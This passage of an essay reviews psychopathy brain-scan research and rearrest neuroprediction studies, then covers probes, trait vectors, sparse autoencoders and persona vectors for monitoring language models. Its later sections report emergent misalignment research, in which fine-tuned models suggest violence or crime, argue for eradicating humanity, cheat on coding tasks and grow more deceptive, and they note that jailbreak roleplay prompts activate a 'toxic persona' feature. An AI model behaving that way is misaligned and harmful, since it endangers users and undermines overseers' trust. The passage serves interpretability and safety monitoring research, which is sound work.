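Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher and one of Jalava's co-authors, thinks confounds like these may explain the few positive findings. In his 2025 book *Psychopathy Unmasked*, he reviewed three decades of MRI research and concluded that there is no reliable evidence linking PCL-R psychopathy to brain abnormalities "of any kind". In an excerpt, *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, he contrasts this conclusion with claims in popular books by leading researchers. Kiehl, for example, wrote that the consistency of psychopaths' brain abnormalities "never ceased to amaze me".

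The evidence is less consistent than Kiehl described. Johanson's team reviewed 118 imaging studies and concluded that abnormalities in limbic and paralimbic regions appear to be associated with psychopathy. But the findings they summarised include both smaller and larger amygdalae, and a nucleus accumbens (part of the striatum) that was 13 per cent smaller in one study and enlarged in others. Larsen is right that nobody has established a specific abnormality that reliably appears in people with high psychopathy scores.

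Studies with low statistical power can miss real differences, so their null results do not show that psychopaths' brains are normal. But low power also makes the positive results less trustworthy, so it is not a reason to believe the theories those results seemed to support.

Defenders can also say that the PCL-R total groups together people who differ. A cold, careful fraudster and an impulsive brawler may have similar totals but different brains, and averaging them could hide both patterns. Pieperhoff and colleagues recommend analysing the factors separately for this reason. Some work on people outside prison gives some support to this view. *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density* (Lasko, Chester and colleagues, 2019) found that among 64 undergraduates, those who reported more of the callous and manipulative traits had denser grey matter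 in part of the left prefrontal cortex. The study's other sample, of 80 people in long-term relationships, showed no significant association with overall psychopathy.

Analysing the two factors separately is sensible, but the results so far disagree. Researchers have linked factor 2 to both more and less frontal grey matter. De Brito's meta-analysis linked factor 1 to less grey matter, while Radecki's study of prisoners linked it to a larger cortex. The suggestion that each psychopath's brain is abnormal in a different place is more of a problem for defenders. It could be true, but almost any scan result would be compatible with it, and an abnormality that varies from person to person could not serve as a sign of psychopathy.

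Richards told The Marshall Project that Larsen glosses over a lot of nuance in the book and offers no convincing alternative theory of why a small number of people commit so many crimes. This is a fair challenge to Larsen's wider view that courts should stop using the diagnosis. It has little bearing on the brain scans, because a group can behave distinctively without sharing a visible brain abnormality.

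The strongest evidence against Larsen's "of any kind" claim is Radecki's study, which appeared after Larsen's book. The sample was large, the result held up in men whose data had not been used to build the model, and drug use did not explain it. But all the men came from one research programme, whose staff also did the PCL-R ratings, and the direction of the result surprised the researchers. Another team could test the result by measuring cortical surface area in several hundred prisoners elsewhere, using its own raters and recording each man's head injuries and medication.

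## Can a brain scan predict whether a particular offender will be rearrested?

A brain measure could help to forecast crime even if it cannot identify psychopaths, as long as it differs, on average, between people who will be rearrested and people who won't. *Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known attempt to find such a measure. The team, which included Kent Kiehl, scanned 96 men in two New Mexico prisons before their release and then checked arrest records for up to four years.

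### The go/no-go task

In the scanner, the men watched letters flash on a screen for a quarter of a second each. They had to press a button as quickly as possible whenever they saw an X and do nothing when they saw a K. About 84 per cent of the letters were X's, so pressing became a habit, and the men had to stop themselves each time a K appeared. On average, they wrongly pressed the button for 25 per cent of the K's.

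To measure how each man's brain responded to such mistakes, the researchers took the activity that followed wrong presses and subtracted the activity that followed correct ones. This removes activity that comes from pressing the button. They averaged the result over a sphere with a radius of 14 mm in the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex, which they regard as central to noticing errors and correcting behaviour. They placed the sphere using scans of 102 healthy non-offenders doing the same task. This was good practice, because it kept them from searching the prisoners' brains for whichever spot best matched the arrests.

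The researchers expected that men whose anterior cingulate responded more weakly to their own errors would control their impulses less well and be rearrested sooner. As Poldrack's maps showed, this region is active in studies of all kinds, so a weak response there is poor evidence of any particular mental deficit. But the response can still predict rearrest even if the researchers have misunderstood what it means.

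The follow-up lasted 34.5 months on average and left out minor parole and probation violations. About 53 per cent of the men were rearrested. The rearrest rate was 60 per cent in the half of the men with lower cingulate activity and 46 per cent in the half with higher activity.

### Doubled odds

Aharoni and colleagues reported that low activity roughly doubled the odds of rearrest. The rearrest rate itself was only 1.3 times as high, at 60 per cent compared with 46 per cent. Odds are the probability of rearrest divided by the probability of no rearrest, so a probability of 46 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.46/0.54, or 0.85. Doubling these gives 1.70, which corresponds to a probability of 63 per cent. If the probability starts at 5 per cent, doubling the odds raises it to 9.5 per cent.

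Strictly speaking, the figure is a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which people who have not yet been rearrested are rearrested at a given time. If 3 per cent of these men in one group are rearrested in a month, a hazard ratio of 2 means that about 6 per cent in the comparison group are. Each one-unit fall in cingulate activity multiplied the hazard by 1.96 (95 per cent confidence interval about 1.3 to 2.9), after adjusting for age, the two factors of the PCL-R and their interaction, drug and alcohol problems, and errors on the task. Without adjustment, the hazard ratio was 1.39, and its confidence interval only just excluded 1, which would mean no effect.

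The adjusted model used eight predictors to explain about 51 rearrests, or roughly six per predictor, while statisticians often recommend at least ten. The result depended on the type of crime. For non-violent felonies (serious crimes such as major theft, fraud and drug offences), the hazard ratio was 2.44. Only nine men were rearrested for violence, too few to analyse, so the study provides no evidence that the scan can identify violent men.

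### Accuracy in people not used to fit the model

Aharoni and colleagues estimated the strength of the association in the same men they had used to fit their model, so overfitting may have inflated the estimate. If someone used ordinary linear regression to predict an outcome for 96 men from eight random numbers per man, the model would appear to explain, on average, about 8 per cent (8/95) of the variance, but it would explain none of the variance in new men.

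Aharoni's team published their data, so other researchers could check how well the model predicted rearrest for men it had not been fitted to. Poldrack and his colleague Jeanette Mumford did this using cross-validation, as he reports in *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?* (2013). They divided the men into ten groups, fitted the model to nine, and tested its predictions on the tenth, repeating this until every group had been left out once. They ran the whole procedure 100 times with different divisions.

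They measured error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a rearrest, 0 for none), averaged over everyone. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always predicts 50 per cent scores 0.25. Averaged over the four years, a model that made the same forecast for every man scored 0.214. Adding cingulate activity improved the score to 0.207, and then adding age improved it to 0.203. Poldrack concluded that the scan provided some information about rearrest, but that the gain was "exceedingly small".

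In 2014, Aharoni and colleagues published a further analysis of the same men, *Predictive accuracy in the neuroprediction of rearrest*. It examined discrimination and calibration, which *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* also uses to judge conventional tools. Discrimination is how well a tool separates people who reoffend from people who don't, and calibration is how well its predicted risks match the observed rates of reoffending. If a tool gave a risk of 90 per cent to everyone who later reoffended and 80 per cent to everyone else, it would discriminate perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it would be badly calibrated unless nearly everyone reoffended.

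The 2014 analysis found "modest to strong" accuracy of both kinds. When a reader asked Poldrack about it, he replied that it did not fully address the problem because, unlike his own analysis, it did not examine out-of-sample prediction.

### Adding EEG

Steele, Claus and colleagues (2015) reported much higher accuracy in *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest*. They studied 45 of the 96 men, who had also done the go/no-go task while EEG recorded their brain waves. A positive wave that peaks 200 to 400 milliseconds after a mistake was larger in the men who were later rearrested. The team then trained classifiers to predict which men would be rearrested, testing each man with a classifier trained on the others.

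| Information used by the classifier | Men classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Age, PCL-R factors, drug and alcohol problems | 61% |
| Cingulate activity | 68% |
| EEG | 71% |
| Cingulate activity and EEG | 78% |
| All of the above | 73% |

The 83 per cent figure in the paper's abstract is the share of rearrested men whom the best classifier correctly identified. It correctly identified 71 per cent of the men who were not rearrested.

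These percentages are based on 41 men, 24 of whom were rearrested, so predicting rearrest for everyone would have been right 59 per cent of the time. The best classifier predicted correctly for 32 of the men, and the EEG-only classifier for 29. With so few men, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the best classifier's accuracy runs from about 63 to 88 per cent. Steele and colleagues tried eleven combinations of measures, so the best result is likely to have benefited from luck. A simpler statistical method using the same brain measures was right only 66 per cent of the time.

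The men in this study came from the same sample as those in the 2013 study, so it is not an independent replication of the 2013 finding. In this smaller group, cingulate activity alone did not significantly predict the time to rearrest. The EEG result was new, but it needs testing in other offenders.

### New men and women

*The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, a 2021 dissertation by Allen that Aharoni supervised, is the most important test of the original claim. Allen used the same task and the same brain region in a larger group of men from the same New Mexico research programme. Cingulate activity did not significantly predict rearrest within four years for felonies in general (213 men), non-violent felonies (183 men) or violent felonies (201 men). The 2013 effect had been strongest for non-violent felonies.

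A small sample is unlikely to explain this failure, since Allen had about twice as many men as the original study. In the analysis of all felonies, age at release and both PCL-R factors predicted rearrest, so the records were good enough to reveal some effects. Seventy of the men had scores from the youth version of the checklist, which suggests that some were much younger than the men in the first study, but excluding these scores did not change the results.

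Allen's abstract nevertheless reports modest support for predicting violent felonies in men. That support comes from a supplementary analysis with no four-year limit, in which the effect was marginal. The data on violence also included some of the men from the 2013 study, so it was not a fully independent test.

*Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women* (Allen, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) later reported the dissertation's results for 248 women. Cingulate activity predicted non-violent felony rearrest, but in the opposite direction. Each one-unit increase in activity multiplied the hazard by 1.40 (confidence interval 1.06 to 1.84). The association was weaker and not significant for all felonies combined, and there was none for arrests of any kind. The researchers did not analyse violent felonies because only 29 women were rearrested for one.

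Allen and colleagues describe this as replicating aspects of the earlier work. The same region was related to the same type of crime, but in the opposite direction, so a parole board that applied the 2013 finding to these women would have ranked them in the wrong order. The theory that weak error monitoring leads to crime does not predict this result either. The women may have found the scanner more stressful, and the activity may partly have reflected anxiety, but it was unrelated to anxiety scores in this sample. Traits of borderline personality disorder were related to the activity but could not fully account for its link with rearrest. The link may differ between the sexes, or one or both of the original associations may have been due to chance, which would also explain why the larger group of men showed no effect.

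Zijlmans and colleagues also failed to find the effect in a 2021 study of 127 young men. Allen and colleagues suggest that younger people may have weaker error responses. That could explain a null result in young men, but Allen's own null result in men needs a different explanation.

### What the scan adds to age and criminal record

Scanning prisoners is worthwhile only if it improves on forecasts from information courts already have, an improvement psychologists call incremental validity. Age is free to obtain and predicts rearrest well. Allen cites US Sentencing Commission figures showing that, over eight years, 67.6 per cent of offenders released at 21 or younger were rearrested, compared with 13.4 per cent of those released at 65 or older.

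In the study of women, a model with age and PCL-R scores had an AUROC of 0.683 for non-violent felonies. Adding cingulate activity raised it to 0.701. Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because the researchers fitted the model's weights to the same women they tested it on. They could hardly have reused the cingulate weight from the 2013 study of men, because it had the opposite sign.

Comparing the scan with criminal record is harder, because Aharoni's team did not enter the number of previous arrests as a separate predictor, reasoning that PCL-R factor 2 already reflected it. But factor 2 also covers impulsiveness and irresponsibility, so it measures criminal record imprecisely. If men with long records tend to have weaker cingulate responses, adjusting for factor 2 would remove only part of the record's influence, and the scan could seem to add information that a count of arrests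 would have provided.

The case for scanning is better when the alternative is the go/no-go task alone, which needs only a laptop. In the 2013 study, the number of errors on the task did not predict rearrest after adjustment for the other measures, and Allen and colleagues found no association in women with or without adjustment. In Steele's sample, rearrested men wrongly pressed for 30 per cent of the K's and the others for 22 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. So cingulate activity may contain information that the error count lacks. None of these studies tested whether a longer task or a different inexpensive test would predict rearrest as well as the scan.

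Conventional risk tools are right about 65 to 75 per cent of the time, according to *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare*. In one study it describes, predictions based mainly on convictions, cannabis use and reactive aggression were 68 to 75 per cent accurate, and adding biological measures raised this to 72 to 80 per cent. It also mentions accuracy of up to 82 per cent in other work, including research on blood flow in the brain. The blood-flow study, *Prediction of recidivism in a long-term follow-up of forensic psychiatric patients* (Delfin, Krona and colleagues, 2019), had only 44 participants. Small samples can produce impressive figures by chance, as Marek's team showed for brain–behaviour correlations.

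Another approach uses the scan to improve on age as a predictor. In *Age of gray matters*, published in 2018, Kiehl and colleagues trained a model to estimate age from anatomical scans of 1,332 incarcerated men. A 35-year-old whose brain resembles a typical 25-year-old's might have the higher risk of a younger man. In 93 other men with known outcomes, brain age in the inferior frontal cortex and the front inner part of the temporal lobes, which includes the amygdala, predicted reoffending better than actual age did. Models that combined brain, psychological and behavioural measures did best.

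Anatomical measures are much more reliable than task activity, so brain age is a more promising basis for forecasts. The model that estimated age had not been trained on the 93 men. But the link between brain age and reoffending still needs to be tested in people who were not used to establish it, by another team and with offenders from outside the New Mexico programme. Brain age may also reflect conditions other than a tendency to offend. *The age of violence* found that violent offenders with psychosis had older-looking brains for their age than controls. It found no difference between violent and non-violent people with psychosis, so the measure may have been detecting the illness.

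### The same test at two base rates

The value of a forecast also depends on the base rate. Suppose a scan has a sensitivity and a specificity of 70 per cent each, which is better than most of the evidence supports. The table shows the results it would give for 1,000 released prisoners.

| | Half will be rearrested | 5% will be rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Future rearrests correctly flagged | 350 of 500 | 35 of 50 |
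| Other people wrongly flagged | 150 of 500 | 285 of 950 |
| Flagged people who will be rearrested | 350 of 500 (70%) | 35 of 320 (11%) |

Both base rates are realistic. About half the men in the 2013 study were rearrested for some felony, while 4.8 per cent of the women were first rearrested for a violent one. Parole boards are usually most worried about violence, so the right-hand column is closer to their situation. A flag would still raise the estimated risk from 5 to 11 per cent, which might justify offering someone extra support but would be a poor reason to keep him in prison.

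The 2013 result was weaker than this example. Of the 96 men, about 29 of the 48 with lower activity were rearrested, and about 22 of the other 48. Predicting rearrest for only the low-activity men would have given a sensitivity of 57 per cent (29/51) and a specificity of 58 per cent (26/45). Those predictions would have been right for 55 of the 96 men, compared with 51 if rearrest had been predicted for everyone.

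### One man's risk

Suppose a parole board learns that a prisoner has low cingulate activity and that 60 per cent of such men were rearrested. If the board takes 60 per cent as his risk, it is treating him as a typical member of that group. His later behaviour cannot show whether the estimate was correct, since a man with a 60 per cent risk may well not be rearrested. The board can only check the estimate by looking at the rearrest rate among many men given similar estimates.

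The prisoner also belongs to other groups with different rearrest rates. If he is 50, his age suggests a lower risk. Ideally, the board would use the rate for 50-year-olds with low activity, but a sample of 96 men with an average age of 33 contains very few of them. A statistical model can estimate that rate by assuming that age and brain activity have the same effects in everyone, which may be wrong for this man.

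Even the group's rearrest rate is uncertain. With 48 men in each half, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 46 to 73 per cent for the low-activity half and 33 to 60 per cent for the high-activity half. The prisoner may also have been placed in the wrong half. Elliott's team found an average test-retest reliability of about 0.4 for task fMRI. If cingulate activity had that reliability and followed a bell curve, more than a third of the men would switch halves on a second scan.

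Aharoni and colleagues wrote that repeat reliability must be demonstrated before anyone can have enough confidence in the effect. They used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data to see how much results vary. Bootstrapping shows whether the finding depends on a few unusual men, but not whether the same man would get a similar score if he were scanned again a month later.

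They wrote that even if the doubled odds were replicated, this would not settle whether the scan is suitable for predictions about individuals. They doubted that brain markers could ever outperform existing risk tools by themselves, but thought the markers might improve those tools, perhaps for decisions about access to treatment.

### Rearrest and reoffending

All these studies predict arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime. Many offenders are never caught, and some people are arrested for things they did not do. Suppose half the released men in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime, but the police catch 60 per cent of offenders in one and 30 per cent in the other. The rearrest rates will be 30 and 15 per cent. Any measure that differs between the neighbourhoods will then predict rearrest, even if it is unrelated to how people behave.

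The difference between rearrest and reoffending is a particular problem for a measure of error monitoring. A burglar who learns from his mistakes may commit as many burglaries as a careless one but leave fewer fingerprints. If so, low cingulate activity could predict getting caught without predicting crime. Interviewing released prisoners in confidence about their offences would help to distinguish those who reoffend from those who are caught, although some would not answer honestly.

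Researchers also miss arrests outside the records they search. The 2013 study used national, state and county searches, but the study of women relied on records from New Mexico's courts. A woman who moved to Texas and was arrested there could therefore be counted as not rearrested.

### Brain scans in court

Courts have used claims about offenders' brains to explain past crimes and predict future behaviour. At Brian Dugan's sentencing in 2009, the defence used Kiehl's evidence to explain his crimes, arguing that his impaired self-control was a reason to spare him, but the jury sentenced him to death.

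Capital trials relied on predictions of danger before brain scanning existed. The Marshall Project's *A Dangerous Brain* (2018) describes the trial of Thomas Barefoot, whom a Texas jury convicted in 1978 of killing a police officer. The jury also had to decide whether he would be a continuing threat to society. Two psychiatrists called Barefoot a "criminal psychopath" and testified that there was a "one hundred percent and absolute chance" that he would commit further violence, inside or outside prison. No evidence about groups of offenders could justify such certainty about one man. If someone had measured the error rates of forecasts from brain scans, the defence could at least challenge those rates.

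In Cell Foundation's repost of *A Dangerous Brain*, the philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer explains that defence lawyers are reluctant to use brain evidence because, although he regards it as mitigating, a jury might conclude that a man whose problem is in his brain should be locked up. Federica Coppola would use an offender's brain profile to design sentences based on social and emotional training. This would make an inaccurate scan less harmful, because someone wrongly flagged would get unnecessary training instead of a longer sentence.

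Explaining a past crime and predicting a future one require different evidence. To explain Dugan's crime, the defence needed to show that his brain was already abnormal in 1983, long before Kiehl scanned it, and that the abnormality weakened his control over his actions. Showing that men with similar scans often reoffend would not establish either point. A forecast requires a specified outcome and period, a known base rate, and a model that has predicted accurately for new people like the defendant, but it does not require an explanation of causes.

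In a US capital trial, the defence may present almost any aspect of the defendant's character or history as a reason for mercy, and a juror may give even weak evidence some weight. But prosecutors in Texas who argue that a defendant will be dangerous must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Evidence that is acceptable as a reason for mercy can therefore be too weak to justify execution.

Experts disagree about how soon forecasts from brain scans will be usable. *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* predicts that artificial intelligence will make them available in the near future. Francis Shen, a specialist in law and neuroscience, called the science "not ready for prime time" in the Marshall Project article and thought people were overstating its predictive value. The failure to replicate the 2013 result in a larger group of men supports Shen's view. Better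 algorithms could find patterns that measurements of a single brain region miss, but they would still need large samples of offenders with known outcomes.

If the jury had spared Dugan, he would have spent the rest of his life in prison, so the relevant forecast was whether he would attack guards or other prisoners there. The existing studies followed people after release and mostly recorded non-violent crimes, so they don't measure the right outcome for someone in his position.

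## How is a behavioural trait read from the activations of a language model?

Researchers in the rearrest studies measured brain activity indirectly, usually in a single session, and could not alter a man's brain to see whether his behaviour changed. Researchers who study language models can record every activation, run the same text again and get practically the same numbers, and alter one copy of a model while leaving another unchanged.

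Because a model can be copied, its developer can isolate the effect of training on its activations. Suppose a company fine-tunes a copy of a model, meaning that it trains the copy further on new examples. If it then gives the same text to the original and the fine-tuned copy, any real difference in their activations must come from the fine-tuning. As a control, the company can fine-tune another copy on good answers to the same training questions. Psychologists can't make this comparison with people, because they can't copy a person.

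However, results from one model are results about one individual. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a measure of altruism from 500 prompts, but they gave all of them to one model, Qwen 2.5-7B, which is like scanning one volunteer 500 times. Fine-tuned copies of a model add less variety than the same number of unrelated models would, because the copies share an origin and remain more alike.

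It is also unclear what counts as the individual. One set of weights can serve many conversations at once, and a prompt can make it answer as a polite assistant in one and as a cartoon villain in another. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses which of these, if any, we should identify as a mind. One of its strongest candidates is the model as it runs in a single conversation, and two others also take account of the persona, or character, that the model adopts. A forecaster has to say whose behaviour the forecast is about, even without settling which candidate is a mind. For example, "This model agrees with users' mistakes when nobody has told it to be critical" is a testable claim that includes the prompt in its condition, which "This model is sycophantic" leaves out.

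### Linear probes

At each layer, a model represents a piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, which we can treat as a vector *h*. A linear probe turns this list into a probability that some property is present:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The dot product *w* · *h* multiplies each number in *h* by a weight and adds up the results. The constant *b* is added to this sum, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if *h* = (2, 1), *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −1, the total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and *p* is 0.73.

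To train the probe, researchers label examples as having or lacking the property. They then adjust *w* and *b* to reduce a penalty, which is −ln *p* for an example that has the property and −ln(1 − *p*) for one that lacks it. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the property is present and 1.31 if it isn't.

A model computes a separate *h* for each token (a word or part of a word), so researchers must also decide how to score a whole passage. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for detecting and steering concepts, uses the highest score of any token. This catches a property that appears only briefly, but a single misleading token can cause a harmless passage to be flagged.

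A probe works like the classifiers that neuroscientists train on brain scans, and it too will use anything that separates the training examples. This matters most for deception probes, the subject of the next section.

### Trait vectors

A trait vector is simpler. Researchers collect responses that show a trait and responses that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

*v* = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

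Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation. Cruel responses have an average activation of (5, 4) and kind ones an average of (1, 1), so *v* = (4, 3). The length of *v* is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and dividing by it gives the unit vector (0.8, 0.6). To score a new activation, we project it onto this direction by taking the dot product. An activation of (3, 4) scores

3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8

The average kind response scores 1.4 and the average cruel one 6.4, so the new activation's score of 4.8 is about two-thirds of the way from kind to cruel. An activation of (6, 0) also scores 4.8, although it is far from (3, 4), because the projection ignores every difference at right angles to *v*. A real activation has thousands of dimensions at right angles to *v*.

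Probes and trait vectors can give different weights to the same data. In the earlier example of two brain regions, a classifier gave region B, which carried only noise, a large negative weight to cancel the noise in region A's signal. A trait vector would give B no weight, because B's average is the same with and without the signal. It therefore shows more accurately where the signal is, but separates noisy cases less well. In practice the loss of accuracy may be small, since subtracting averages was among the best ways of detecting concepts in Wu and colleagues' tests.

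Trait vectors also pick up any other difference between the two groups of responses. If the cruel responses are mostly short and the kind ones long, *v* will partly measure length.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and trait vectors require labelled examples, so researchers must already know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given input. Training minimises

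reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

where λ sets the cost of each extra feature. Since only a few features can be active at once, many come to respond to one recognisable topic, such as baseball or sarcasm. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it most. The name is a hypothesis about what the feature represents, and using it to interpret new activity is reverse inference.

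In 2025, several teams found that SAEs were no better than simpler methods at detecting a known property. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new data. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes did not help when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and they often did worse than ordinary probes when the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that ordinary probes were better at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. This and other work led them to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

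Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in an online discussion that these experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on only a few concepts. He thinks this could be false even if SAEs broke activations down perfectly. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a way to describe a network, but it gives no reason to prefer them for detecting a trait that is already known.

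Bad labels partly explain the poor record on steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them to the tags people had put on forum posts. Steering with these features worked almost as well as a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as telling the model what to write about.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are trait vectors that an automated procedure extracts from a description of the trait. Their traits included evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method, which they adapted for their own study:

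1. Write instructions that tell the model to show the trait, and opposite instructions that tell it not to.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction.
3. Ask a second language model to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that fail on either.
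4. Average the activations at one layer over the words of each remaining answer, and subtract one group's average from the other's.

The calculation gives a vector for any trait that someone can describe and the model can act out. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits, including curious, opportunistic and ethical, then classified them by how the model's behaviour changed as steering grew stronger. This second step matters because extracting a vector does not show that the model has the trait.

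The method also relies on the model acting under instructions. A neuroscientist could do something similar by scanning actors as they played cruel and kind characters, then using the difference in brain activity to look for cruelty in other people. This would work only if real and acted cruelty shared some pattern of brain activity. For language models, we need evidence that a tendency the model shows without being asked appears along the same direction as an instructed performance of it.

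### Three kinds of forecast

Researchers use these measurements to make forecasts that are easy to confuse.

| What they measure | What they forecast |
|---|---|
| Activations on a prompt, before the model answers | The trait in that answer |
| The change in activations after fine-tuning | The trait in the fine-tuned model |
| Training data or test questions, before fine-tuning | The trait after fine-tuning |

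A prediction of the model's next answer describes a passing state. It could help a company block a bad answer, but it is little help in predicting how the model will respond to other prompts. Fine-tuning makes a lasting change to the weights, so predicting its effects comes closer to predicting a disposition. Chen's team also used persona vectors to predict and reduce the changes in character that fine-tuning causes, and to filter training data.

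Some evidence that activations can forecast a language model's answers is weaker than it looks. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested prompts that a language model had written to specify a trait at five levels. The projections rose roughly in line with the level, which the paper describes as predictive validity. But this test compares instructions with activations and doesn't measure the model's answers. A model might accurately represent an instruction to be cruel and then refuse to follow it.

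Sun and Zhang found that when instructions made their model's answers more altruistic, the projections onto the altruism vector were also larger. However, they averaged the activations over the words of the answer, so the projection reflects an answer the model has already given. A forecast of the answer would have to use activations from before its first word.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on a set of test questions, then fine-tuned it on narrow data that made many of its answers harmful. The activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This is useful for finding the situations in which a model is likely to give misaligned answers, but it is a different task from predicting whether a given set of training data will make the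 model misaligned at all.

### Emergent misalignment

The harmful behaviour in that study is known as emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

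*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main study of the effect, reports similar results from training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting in response to a request for ways to make money fast. Training on good advice in the same fields did not cause this.

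The team looked for an internal explanation by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features and recorded each feature's average activity while the models answered 44 test questions. They picked 1,000 features whose activity had increased after fine-tuning and steered the model with each one. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misaligned and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

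The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm. The team suggests that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate the characters who would give such advice, including their other habits.

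The toxic persona feature is also strongly active on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by asking it to play a character. So it is active both when a model plays a character on request and when it misbehaves without being asked to. This supports the assumption behind persona vectors, at least for this kind of misbehaviour.

### An early warning at 5 per cent

The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments (an AUROC of 1). However, Wang and colleagues had ranked the features by their average increase in nine of the misaligned models, so this was not an independent test. A model they trained to cheat on programming tasks is a better test. It gave no misaligned answers on the main evaluation, but it had become more deceptive in other tests, and the feature had also become more active.

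The team also varied the proportion of bad training examples. The feature became substantially more active even when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the behavioural test found no misalignment at that level. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad.

Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning. In this experiment, the feature was a sign that adding more bad data would cause trouble. Nobody showed that the model trained on 5 per cent bad data would itself misbehave. It may have had no tendency to do so, or one too weak for the test to detect. A model that gives a malicious answer once in a thousand times has a 96 per cent chance of giving none in a test with one answer to each of 44 questions.

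The researchers also note that their case was easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, their questions brought it out readily, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the harmful change was likely to be among the largest. Even so, a large change in a feature is by itself a poor guide to whether the feature is related to misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the comparison in four other models and examined the features that had changed most. Most of these had no apparent connection with alignment and responded to things like the structure of a conversation.

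About 120 examples of secure code were also enough to make the model trained on insecure code behave well again on almost every question. A reading therefore applies only to the version of the model that researchers measured, and a little further training can make the reading out of date.

### One label for different kinds of misbehaviour

Two models can get the same misalignment score but misbehave differently, just as a cold fraudster and an impulsive brawler can get the same total on the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways.

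They also use a stricter definition of emergent misalignment. Both the question and the harmful content of the answer must lie outside the subject of the training data, and the change in behaviour must not be due to a loss of ability. This excludes a model that learned to give bad medical advice and gives more of it, as well as a model that makes false statements because fine-tuning damaged its knowledge.

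Wang and colleagues found that steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. Someone who monitored only the toxic persona feature might therefore miss a model that had started to mislead people in a milder tone.

Misalignment can also involve features that become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Many of the most important ones respond to answers, explanations and advice. The one that fell furthest is especially active where the assistant's turn begins. Restoring it by steering reduced misaligned answers to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. But subtracting such features from the original model often did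 little to make it misaligned. A low reading could therefore mean that a model has lost some protection without acquiring a tendency to do harm.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks a model's movement along several trait vectors at intervals during training and checks the results against Betley's behavioural questions. Using several vectors can distinguish changes that a single score would combine, but it covers only the traits that somebody thought to include.

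### The effect of the training method

How well a trait vector predicts the changes from fine-tuning may depend on the fine-tuning method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on insecure code in two ways. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, moved the models' activations towards a misaligned persona. The cosine between this movement and the persona's direction was 0.11 to 0.15, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Training on secure code gave a cosine of about 0. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, moved the activations away from the persona even though the code was insecure.

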